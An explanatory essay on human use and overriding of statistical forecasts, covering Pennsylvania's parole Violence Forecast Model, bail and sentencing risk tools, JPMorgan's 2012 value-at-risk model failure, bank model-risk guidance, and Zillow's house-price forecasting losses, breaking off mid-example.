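In 2008, after two parolees shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, later funded a forecasting tool called the Violence Forecast Model. It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each built from a different random sample of past cases and whose predictions are combined into one. For each inmate, it forecast an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest.

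Board members decided which crimes counted as violent and how much worse one kind of error was than another, according to the notes in the journal version of Berk's *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (2017). The forecasts therefore reflected some of the members' own judgements about which mistakes mattered most.

Members received each forecast before the parole interview, with a reliability rating based on the share of the model's decision trees that produced it. A share above 0.5 was rated high, 0.4 to 0.5 medium, and anything lower low. The rating measured how consistently the trees agreed, not how often such forecasts came true. The forecast did not recommend release or refusal, and state law required members to use their own discretion. They could overrule a forecast by, for example, releasing an inmate who was predicted to commit a violent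 crime.

Berk projected that if the board released only inmates with a "no arrest" forecast, 27% of them would be re-arrested within two years, compared with 58% of those it had been releasing. The forecasts' accuracy soon persuaded sceptical members. But the comparison leaves out how many fewer inmates the board would release under that rule, and any board can lower its re-arrest rate by releasing only its safest inmates.

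### Who the board released

While the system was being introduced, some forecasts were not ready by the hearing. Berk obtained them afterwards, so he could compare how the board treated inmates with the same forecast when members could and could not see it. Whether a forecast arrived on time seemed to have little to do with the inmate, and the two groups were alike in most respects. However, staff gave priority to inmates serving time for violent crimes, who made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without. The groups also differed in average prior convictions (3.8 and 5.3), a difference Berk does not discuss.

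At first parole hearings, the board released 62% of inmates when the forecast was late and 58% when it was on time. About half of this 4-point difference could come from the groups' different shares of violent offenders. Across all hearings, the board paroled 52% of inmates convicted of violent crimes and 62% of the others, so a group with 20 percentage points more violent offenders would have a release rate about 2 points lower (0.20 × 10).

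The table shows the release rates at first hearings for inmates with high-reliability forecasts.

| Current conviction | Forecast | Released, forecast late | Released, forecast available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
| Nonviolent | Other arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Nonviolent | No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Violent | Violent arrest | 40% | 41% |
| Violent | Other arrest | 47% | 45% |
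| Violent | No arrest | 58% | 60% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to release inmates whom the model classified as safe, probably because both relied on much of the same information. Only the first row changed much. This makes sense, because members had traditionally treated a violent conviction as the main sign of danger, so they learned more from a forecast of violence when an inmate had no such conviction. Berk nevertheless finds no evidence that the overall pattern of releases changed. He does not give the number of inmates in each row, so it is hard to tell whether the 15-point fall was due to chance.

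Berk also estimated how many individual decisions the forecasts would have changed. He trained another random forest to imitate the board's decisions when forecasts were available, then applied it to 5,153 inmates whose forecasts had been late. The model predicted the opposite decision for 17% of the inmates the board had released and 48% of those it had refused. If the board released 62% of these inmates, that is 0.62 × 17 + 0.38 × 48 = 29% of cases. But the model could reproduce the board's decisions only about 70% of the time, so it would have differed from the board in about 30% of cases even if the forecasts had changed nothing.

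A fuller report on the same project, Berk and Fink (2016), *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, used a better method. It compared two models that predicted the board's decision for each inmate, one trained on decisions made with forecasts and the other on decisions made without them. The two predictions differed in about 13% of first hearings. Even this figure may overstate the forecasts' effect, because two models trained on different inmates would disagree on some cases anyway.

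### Whether re-arrests fell

To study re-arrests, Berk compared inmates released before and after forecasts became generally available in late 2012. His method, a regression discontinuity design, estimates a trend over time and tests whether arrests dropped below it when the forecasts arrived. For violent crime, the equation is

log(P(violent arrest) / P(no arrest)) = a + b × after + c × date

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. A second equation does the same for other arrests. Among 10,381 people released at their first hearing, b was −0.42 for violent arrests under supervision, which means that the odds were e^(−0.42) = 0.66 times what the trend implied. For other arrests the multiplier was 0.81.

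The starting odds were about 0.05 for a violent arrest and 0.48 for any other arrest, each compared with no arrest. In probability terms, the share of parolees with any arrest fell from 34.6% to 29.7%, a reduction of about 14%. Berk describes this as roughly half of what he had projected if the board relied only on the forecasts, but he had projected a reduction of about 50%, so 14% is closer to a quarter. The starting share of 34.6% is also far below the 58% he gives elsewhere for inmates released at first hearings, and the paper does not explain the difference.

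The fall looks large for the number of decisions that changed. By Berk and Fink's estimates, the forecasts would have led the board to refuse about 11 of every 100 inmates it would otherwise have released, and to release about 11 others in their place. For this exchange to prevent five arrests, the first 11 would need an arrest rate about 45 percentage points higher than their replacements'. Berk acknowledges that the reduction may seem too good to be true. He measured the forecasts' effect on decisions during the introductory period, and suggests that they may have influenced the board more afterwards.

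Berk and Fink found no statistically significant change in the other three groups of inmates they studied. Among people who had broken the terms of an earlier parole, the odds of a violent arrest rose by 66%, although this could be due to chance. Across all the groups combined, the odds fell by 34% for violent arrests and 9% for other arrests.

The late forecasts provide fairly good evidence about the board's decisions, because the delays were close to random assignment. The evidence on re-arrests is weaker, because the forecasts arrived gradually. There was no single date on which arrests should have dropped, and other changes at about the same time could have produced the same result. A reviewer of the journal version suggested the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a criminal justice reform programme, as one possibility. Discussing the forecasts may also have made members think more carefully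 about risk, in which case training without a forecast might have had some of the same effect.

### What the board uses now

The board was still using the Violence Forecast Model in its deliberations in 2019, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *DOC Parolee Homicides Review* (2019). The guidelines in force since January 2023 do not mention the model, and it is unclear whether members still see it. The Pennsylvania Code's *Parole Guidelines* (2022) now bases the recommendation to grant or refuse parole on a preparedness score and an older risk scale, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). Berk's forecasts had been much more accurate than the LSI-R. Work on the guidelines paused from late 2020 to early 2022 while the state developed a new risk instrument, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *State Parole*, but the adopted version kept the LSI-R.

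The LSI-R risk scale matters less than its place in the guidelines suggests, because it affects the recommendation only for inmates who score eight or nine out of a possible 11 points for preparedness. The guidelines always recommend refusing parole to inmates with seven or fewer points and granting it to those with ten or eleven. For inmates with eight or nine points, they recommend release if the risk is low but not if it is high. If the risk is medium, the recommendation depends on whether the inmate counts as a violent offender.

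Four of the 11 points come from the interviewers' judgement of matters such as motivation and acceptance of responsibility. For an inmate with six of the other seven points, the guidelines recommend refusing parole if the interviewers award one point and granting it if they award all four. Members can therefore often get the recommendation they want without having to overrule it, so a low rate of overrides would not show that they defer to the guidelines.

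The guidelines are advisory, but whenever the board departs from them it must record its reason and send the form to the sentencing commission within 30 days. Common reasons include an outstanding warrant to hold the inmate, advice from the judge or prosecutor, and having less than a year left on the sentence. Pennsylvania therefore has a record of overrides, but the guidelines do not require anyone to compare the reasons with what the inmates later did.

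### Missing outcomes and missing aims

Such a comparison would be difficult. If a judge releases a defendant against a tool's advice, the court will learn whether the defendant commits a crime or misses a court date, but if she jails someone the tool considers safe, nobody will know what that person would have done. Nor can a company know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and because of it, half of all overrides may have no visible result.

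Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes when courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of those released fail, meaning they commit a crime or miss a court date. A lenient judge with similar cases releases 90, and 18 of them fail. The lenient judge's 20 additional releases led to eight additional failures, so the failure rate among defendants whom only the strict judge would jail is about 8 / 20 = 40%. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and it can't be used to estimate the failure rate among the ten defendants whom both would jail.

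Decision-makers may also have aims that the forecast leaves out. A sentencing judge may consider what punishment a crime deserves as well as the risk of reoffending. A hiring manager who has to fill a shift by Monday may choose an applicant who can start at once over the one with the best test score. Evaluating these decisions only by the outcome the tool predicts would count a difference in aims as a mistake.

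Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, describe how Kleinberg and colleagues tried to avoid both difficulties. They studied bail decisions in a place where judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest, and they used differences in leniency between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. Judges released defendants with a 75% risk of failure almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, releasing defendants according to an algorithm's ranking could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. A model trained only to imitate the judges also outperformed them, which suggests that the judges applied their own standards inconsistently.

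### Judges and managers who overruled the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang applied similar methods to overrides of bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better, but the sample had only 62 judges, so that group was about six people.

The researchers looked for an explanation in case-report information that the algorithm did not use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Only the better judges, then, chose extra information that was useful. Having such information does not guarantee a good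 override, although it helped Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners catch faulty scores.

In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test increased the average time new workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Some of these exceptions may have helped, but the firms would probably have kept workers longer on average if they had allowed fewer exceptions.

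Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges often departed from the advice. They were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth can indicate a higher risk of reoffending and also be a reason for leniency, so the judges may have been pursuing a different aim from the one the tool was designed for. They also used the tool less over time, which is the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias.

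Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the tool consistently would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. But they assumed that people in prison, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the people judges imprisoned were more dangerous than their scores suggested, reoffending would have increased by more than the simulation showed.

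Different aims do not justify every pattern of overrides. In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the tool's advice. Albright studied a Kentucky reform that based the recommended default for bail on a defendant's risk score. As Lee and colleagues note in their admissions paper, judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Their discretion therefore widened the racial gap in detention before trial. A court that counted only total overrides would not notice this disparity.

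Most of this research compares different judges or different periods. The first randomised field trial in this area tested the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that scores defendants on nine factors. Judges saw the assessment in only some of the 1,891 cases. They followed its recommendation in 70% of those cases, but seeing it did not significantly change their error rates. The 70% figure is weak evidence of influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool.

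A modest effect is still possible. If the two groups were about equal in size and roughly 30% of defendants had the measured outcome, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points. The judges' overrides may also have been useful, because a related analysis found that relying on the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' unaided decisions did.

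Less rigorous studies tend to give more favourable results for risk tools. Viljoen and colleagues' review of 22 observational studies found that the odds of reoffending were 15% lower with the tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Berk's results on re-arrests warrant similar caution because they also come from a comparison without random assignment.

### Scoring 100 overrides

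Suppose a parole board's policy is to refuse parole to anyone with more than a 35% chance of re-arrest. Over several years, it overrides the forecasts for 100 inmates above that limit and releases them. Within two years of release, 40 are re-arrested and 60 are not. The members might say that 60 of their 100 overrides were right.

That number means little without a comparison. If the forecasts gave these inmates an average risk of 45%, about 55 of them should have avoided arrest even if the members had chosen whom to release by lottery. The members did better by five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their overrides also failed by the board's own standard. Its limit is a 35% arrest rate, so the overrides would have had to result in fewer than 35 arrests to be useful, and they resulted in 40.

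The result may look different once the board separates the overrides by reason:

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Arrests the forecasts implied | Actual arrests | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed job and housing | 40 | 18 | 10 | 25% |
| Good impression at the interview | 60 | 27 | 30 | 50% |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 40 | 40% |

Members who overrode the forecast because a prisoner had a confirmed job and housing seem to have had useful information that the model lacked. The people they released had eight fewer arrests than expected, which is unlikely to be chance, and their arrest rate was below the limit. Members who relied on the interview did no better than the forecast. The board could keep making overrides based on jobs and housing, ask its analysts to add both to the model, and require stronger evidence for overrides based on interviews. But it should first confirm the pattern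 on later cases, because a log with 20 different reasons will probably contain one that looks successful by luck.

The comparison also depends on the forecast being accurate for this kind of inmate. If people with a forecast of 45% are arrested only 38% of the time, the members' 40 arrests are slightly worse than a lottery would produce. The analysts can check this only with people the board has released, and few of them may be high-risk.

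A useful log would record the forecast, the decision and the reason before anyone knows the outcome, and set a date to check it. It should distinguish reasons based on better information from those based on a different aim. If a board releases an inmate because his sentence ends in three months anyway, a later arrest does not show that the reason was wrong. The board can instead check whether it applies that reason consistently, including to inmates of different races.

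The log should also include decisions that followed the forecast. If it covers only overrides, it will record the mistakes members make by overruling the forecast but not those they make by following it. That would give members a reason to defer to the forecast even when they know something important. Restricting overrides, as the property company Zillow allegedly did with its house-price forecasts, would leave fewer chances to learn what people know that the model leaves out.

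None of this shows what would have happened to people the board refused to release. A bank could test similar refusals by approving a small random share of the loans that its model recommends but its staff want to refuse. The losses would be limited, and the results would show whether the staff's objections were sound. A parole board could hardly release people at random, so it would have to rely on differences between panels that hear similar cases.

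The method suits a credit committee or a hiring department better than a board of directors, because a board that makes one major acquisition every three years would need 300 years to collect 100 overrides, even if it overruled the forecast every time. A board can still check the reason for a single override. If it rejects a deal with a favourable forecast because it expects the target's largest customer to leave, it can find out a year later whether the customer left.

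## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the rules on challenging models

Pennsylvania's parole board had to decide every case, whatever the forecast, but in many companies a forecast also determines whether senior people consider a question at all. A bank may make its traders explain themselves only when the predicted loss on their portfolio exceeds a limit. If a new model brings the prediction below the limit, they no longer have to, even though the portfolio is as risky as before.

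In January 2012, a new model at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, roughly halved the reported risk of the unit that held a portfolio of credit derivatives. The portfolio went on to lose about $6.2 billion. The case became known as the "London Whale", a nickname that other traders gave Bruno Iksil, who traded the portfolio from London, because his positions were so large. In January 2013, the bank released a report by its own task force and a review by a committee of its board (ABF Journal, 2013). The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a long report on the case in March 2013.

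### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is a forecast of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $95 million at the 95% level should lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in 20.

Banks estimate VaR from past price movements. In the simplest version, daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the 95% VaR is 1.645 times their standard deviation. A standard deviation of $58 million therefore gives a VaR of about $95 million, and a mistake that halves the estimated size of price movements also halves VaR.

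VaR does not measure how much a portfolio could lose on its worst days. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $95 million even if one would typically lose $110 million on such days and the other $2 billion.

### The breached limit and the new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Iksil's portfolio, a small part of this, held contracts whose value depended on the perceived risk that companies would default on their debts. It was originally meant to make money in a credit crisis, when the bank's loans would lose value.

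In late 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce the capital that the bank had to hold against its investments. Selling the portfolio's positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought large positions that were meant to offset them. As a result, the portfolio's net size (the amount of debt the contracts covered, minus opposing positions) rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, according to the Senate report.

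In mid-January 2012, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and, for four days in a row, pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers were told by email that the CIO was the main cause and that it expected approval for an improved model by the end of the month. By one estimate, the new model would reduce the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. On 23 January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

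The CIO had started work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, partly because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. The breach made approval urgent. The model's developer worked for the CIO and had never built a VaR model before. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the CIO, had to approve his work, and CIO staff pressed the group to move quickly.

The task force found that the group required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened. The group also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because it assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The group approved the model on 30 January. The CIO's VaR for 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

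### The spreadsheet error

The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. The Model Review Group noticed this and called the process "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The group approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the calculations, but the bank never upgraded its systems to do so.

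One mistake concerned the size of price movements. The developer meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gives 0.2 / 2.1 = 9.5% and the actual one gives 0.2 / 4.2 = 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every movement it applied to.

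The error in this formula probably lowered VaR, but by an unknown amount. The task force could not establish when the error had entered the calculation or whether it affected every contract, and it thought that other changes in the model would have offset part of the effect. The new model also differed from the old one by design, so the error alone may not explain why VaR fell by half.

### What managers, directors and investors heard

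Senior managers knew about the breach and the new model, and could explain both by saying that the old model had overstated the risk. The bank gave similar information in January to its main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Senate report criticises the OCC for not following it up.

JPMorgan's board concluded in its own review that management had not told the directors on its Risk Policy Committee about the portfolio's growing problems in time for them to respond. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012), the bank described the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter as poor, and acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio's growing complexity.

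Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. In early April, newspapers reported on the "whale", and on 10 April alone the portfolio lost about $400 million. Three days later, Dimon called the press coverage "a complete tempest in a teapot", and the bank published its first-quarter results, reporting the CIO's average VaR as $67 million without mentioning that it had changed the model.

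On 10 May, the bank disclosed that it had lost about $2 billion on the portfolio since the start of the second quarter. According to a 2013 order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank nevertheless stated in the quarterly report it filed at that time that its disclosure controls were effective. The bank also went back to the old model and corrected the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter to $129 million. By the end of June, the portfolio had lost $5.8 billion for the year, and the final total was at least $6.2 billion, according to the Senate report.

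### How a lower number kept the portfolio off the agenda

Under the old model, the CIO would have remained in breach of its $95 million VaR limit. Its corrected average for the first quarter was 36% above the limit, so it would have had to cut its risk by about a quarter to comply. Otherwise, senior managers would have had to keep approving exceptions, and they could have asked at each request why the portfolio was growing. The new model put the average at $67 million, so the CIO did not have to request exceptions. If the new model consistently halved VaR, the $95 million limit allowed positions that the old model would have put at $190 million.

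The breach prompted little discussion while it lasted. Dimon approved a higher risk limit without requiring the traders to reduce risk, and the promise of a better model made the breach look like a measurement problem. The new model's lower risk estimate was therefore influencing managers before the bank had adopted the model.

The CIO's other risk measures did not lead to effective action either. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

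| Measure | Result in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | Above the CIO's limit and the bank's limit in January | Managers raised the bank's limit, and the bank adopted a new model |
| Sensitivity to a small rise in the cost of insuring debt | More than 1,000% above its limit by mid-April | CIO staff argued that the measure was misleading |
| Possible loss over a year in very bad conditions | $6.3 billion in late February | A senior CIO risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like garbage |

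The last figure is very close to the eventual loss, but it estimated an extreme outcome, so the match does not show that it was accurate. It is hard to claim that a correct VaR would have stopped the traders, because the staff had found reasons to dismiss every other figure that was too high and might have done the same with VaR. The strongest argument that VaR mattered is that news of the breach of its limit had reached the chief executive within about a week. VaR was also the measure that outsiders could see in the bank's published results.

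The losses came from the trading strategy. The traders, rather than a risk model, chose the position, which was so large that they could not sell it without moving prices against themselves. Managers had also given them conflicting aims: to reduce the capital requirement, avoid losses from selling, and keep some protection against a crisis. Lower risk figures could also reduce the capital requirement, which gave staff another reason to welcome them.

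Concealed losses also delayed discussion. Traders normally value such contracts at the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices. According to the Senate report, the London traders moved towards more favourable prices within that range as losses grew. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year. At midpoint prices, the losses would have been $593 million. In July the bank reduced its first-quarter revenue by $660 million to correct the valuations. US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues in 2013 but dropped the charges in 2017, so no court decided whether the two had committed a crime.

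The false valuations and the faulty VaR hid, respectively, existing losses and the risk of future ones. Either alone could have kept the portfolio off the agenda, so it is impossible to say how much of the $6.2 billion loss the bank would have avoided with a sound model.

Other companies can miss a problem in the same way without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a construction company sends a project to its board only if the predicted cost overrun is above £5 million. Its analysts then revise the model, and every prediction falls by a third. A project with a predicted overrun of £7 million now has one of £4.7 million, so it no longer goes to the board. The directors see a shorter list of troubled projects and may conclude that management has improved.

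A devil's advocate or a round of private estimates would not help with this project, because those safeguards work only on questions that the board discusses. The board could require management to report any change of model that takes an item below a threshold, with the old and new figures side by side. It could also add a trigger that does not depend on the model. JPMorgan's CIO had no limit on the size of this portfolio, and a simple one would have drawn attention to the portfolio as it tripled.

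### Effective challenge in the 2011 guidance

When JPMorgan changed its model, US bank supervisors had already published guidance meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by people who can identify its limits and get it changed. These people need to understand the model, have incentives that do not depend on its approval, and have enough influence for others to act on their objections.

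The guidance asked banks to have each model validated by people who did not build or use it. They would check whether its theory and data made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with outcomes. Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models, so that all of them were reviewed, and boards had to oversee all of this. JPMorgan had much of it in place, at least formally.

| What the guidance asked for | What happened at JPMorgan |
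|---|---|
| Independent validation | A separate group reviewed the model, but under pressure from the unit that wanted it |
| Back-testing | The group required little of it and did not compare the results with the old model's |
| Monitoring after approval | The manual spreadsheets stayed in use, although reviewers knew of the problem |
| An inventory of models | The bank knew that the model existed, so an inventory could not have exposed the fault |
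| Board oversight | The directors' risk committee learned of the portfolio's problems too late |

The weakness lay mostly in the influence and incentives of the people who could challenge the model. Some risk managers in the Chief Investment Office (CIO) did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and its risk committee met infrequently, according to the CFO. The unit's new chief risk officer was still learning the job when the traders built up the worst positions. The Model Review Group could refuse approval, but doing so would have left the CIO in breach of its limit.

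The direction of the error probably also mattered, because CIO staff already believed that the old model overstated the risk and expected a much lower number. If the spreadsheet had doubled VaR by mistake, the traders would have had a strong reason to look for the fault. Reviewers can correct for this by checking welcome results as thoroughly as unwelcome ones.

A few weeks of proper back-testing could have exposed a fault this large. Under the bell-curve assumption, losses exceed a correct 95% VaR on one day in 20. If the model's VaR is half the correct figure, the threshold falls from 1.645 to 0.82 standard deviations, and losses exceed it on about one day in five. A reviewer should see about four of these losses in 20 trading days instead of one.

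If the days are independent, a reviewer who investigates whenever there are four or more large losses in 20 days would raise a false alarm about a correct model 1.6% of the time and catch the one with the halved VaR about 61% of the time. After 60 days the difference would be clearer, with about 12 large losses instead of three. But traders who understate their losses also reduce the number of days on which losses appear to exceed VaR, so the reviewer needs prices from outside the trading unit.

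Comparing the old and new models on the same positions would have been quicker still. A difference of $66 million on a single day would have given the reviewers something specific to explain, although it would not have shown which model was right.

### US guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

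The new version still covers validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside suppliers, but gives banks more freedom to decide how much checking a model needs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, or to smaller banks whose use of models is unusually heavy or complex. It also says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it.

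JPMorgan's size would put it well within the group for which the guidance is most relevant. Its VaR model would meet the guidance's definition of a model, because it used statistical theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate. The definition excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, which is a little awkward because a misplaced division contributed to the failure at JPMorgan. A bank that reviewed only the theory behind such a model could miss the same error today. The exclusion also covers many of the figures that reach a board, such as the expected savings from an acquisition, added up in a finance team's spreadsheet.

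Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, but FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes an exception for urgent business needs, provided the bank has compensating controls. The CIO could have claimed such a need in January 2012. One suitable control would be to keep applying the limit to the old model's figure until validators finish reviewing the new model. The unit could then use the new model for its own analysis but not to end a breach of the limit.

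The agencies' guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, as the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains. A machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults is covered, for example. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as a language model that writes text, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include.

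If a US bank's directors ask a language model how likely an acquisition is to succeed, this guidance does not cover the forecast. FindKnowDo adds that the agencies expect banks' existing governance practices to guide the controls on such tools, so each bank has to decide what checks are enough. In April, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

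### What the UK regulator asks of boards

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, takes a broader approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to every type of model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23 model risk management principles for banks*, 2023).

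The governance principle requires directors to promote an understanding of model risk, decide how much of it the bank will accept, and receive and challenge regular reports on it, according to *PRA issues supervisory statement SS1/23 model risk management principles for banks*, a summary by the software company CIMCON. The bank must also make a suitable senior manager responsible for the overall framework. The audit committee should receive reports on how well the framework works for financial reporting.

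Directors could use those reports to ask which models have changed since the last meeting and which limits the bank would have breached under the old versions. JPMorgan's directors would have needed both answers in early 2012. But the effect of a duty to challenge reports depends on what management puts in them. A report that described the new VaR model only as an improvement would have given directors little reason to object.

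SS1/23 defines a model broadly but applies only to UK-based firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It does not cover foreign banks' UK branches, although the regulator thinks they may find it useful, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. JPMorgan held Iksil's positions through the London branch of its US bank, so even if SS1/23 had existed in 2012, it would not have applied directly to the model.

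The UK regulator has no separate principle for AI and expects banks to manage the risks of machine learning under the same principles that apply to other models. It received considerable feedback on this point during its consultation. According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, for instance, some AI systems combine data, models and other technology from several departments, which makes it harder to give one team responsibility for them.

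The UK definition of a model includes qualitative inputs and outputs, so it is broad enough to cover a language model whose answers inform a decision. If a UK bank subject to the rules used a language model to forecast whether an acquisition would succeed, it would probably have to list the model, validate it and monitor its results. A US bank could use the same tool without falling under the American guidance.

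A language model bought from a supplier is difficult to validate because the supplier may not reveal how it was built. Deloitte notes that the regulator accepts this but expects banks to obtain enough information to validate their own use of an external model. For an acquisition forecast, the bank could again test the model on newly announced deals. It could also check whether rewording the question slightly changes the probability. If one wording gives 50% and another 60%, the bank should not let a 54.5% threshold determine whether the deal reaches the board.

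## Zillow's house-price forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, used forecasts to help set the price of every house it bought, whereas JPMorgan's model measured the risk of positions that its traders had already chosen. From April 2018, the Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold houses. In 2019, it set a target of 5,000 purchases a month. Zillow closed the business in November 2021, after agreeing to pay more for thousands of houses than it expected to get back.

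### The last months of Zillow Offers

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The balance sheet in Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2* (2021) shows that its stock of houses grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. Borrowing under its credit facilities quadrupled to $2.67 billion over the same period.

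In mid-October, Zillow stopped new purchases for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Zillow announced the closure the next day, 2 November.

Zillow (2021) announced that it had written down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet finished buying. It also planned to cut about 25% of its workforce, or 1,600 to 2,000 people, depending on which count of its employees is right.

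These losses covered about 18,000 houses, of which Zillow owned 9,800 and had 8,200 under contract (RISMedia, 2021, citing the Wall Street Journal). Losses at the top of Zillow's range, $569 million, would average about $31,600 a house.

### Forecasting a price several months ahead

On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said that the business depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead. It had aimed to keep its average result within 2% of break-even, after costs. It made 5.76% on the houses it sold in the second quarter of 2021, but expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth quarter.

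Forecasting errors specific to one house, such as missing a damp cellar, largely cancel out across thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market shifts every forecast in the same direction. If a model assumes that prices will rise by 1.5% a month and they stay flat for four months, every house is worth about 6% less than forecast.

Delays make such errors larger, because the company has to forecast prices further ahead. At the third quarter's rate of sale, Zillow would have needed almost ten months to sell the 9,800 houses it owned, rather than the three to six months it had planned for.

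Growth in purchases is also a misleading signal when the market turns. When prices rise faster than the model forecasts, offers are too low and many owners refuse them, so the company misses its purchase target but makes money on the few houses it buys. When price growth slows and the model still forecasts faster growth, offers are too high and more owners accept them, so purchases increase just as they become unprofitable.

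### Accurate forecasts and unprofitable purchases

A buyer can lose money on forecasts that are right on average, even if the market doesn't change. Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses, and each would bring in $400,000 after renovation and selling costs. It forecasts $380,000 for 100 of them, $400,000 for another 100 and $420,000 for the rest, so the average forecast is right. The company offers $10,000 less than each forecast, which should leave a profit of $10,000 a house.

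Owners accept high offers more readily than low ones:

| Forecast | Offer | Owners who accept (of 100) | Profit or loss per house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | $370,000 | 2 | +$30,000 | +$60,000 |
| $400,000 | $390,000 | 8 | +$10,000 | +$80,000 |
| $420,000 | $410,000 | 20 | −$10,000 | −$200,000 |

The company buys 30 houses and loses $60,000 in total. Its forecasts have an average error of zero across all 300 houses, but they are $12,000 too high on average for the 30 it buys, which is more than its planned profit per house. Economists call this adverse selection. The losses can be larger in practice because owners know about defects that the model has missed.

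The 10% acceptance rate in the example is realistic, because Zillow told investors that it had bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer.

Now suppose managers want to buy more houses, so they add $20,000, or about 5%, to every offer. Assume 40 of 100 owners would accept $430,000 and none would accept $350,000.

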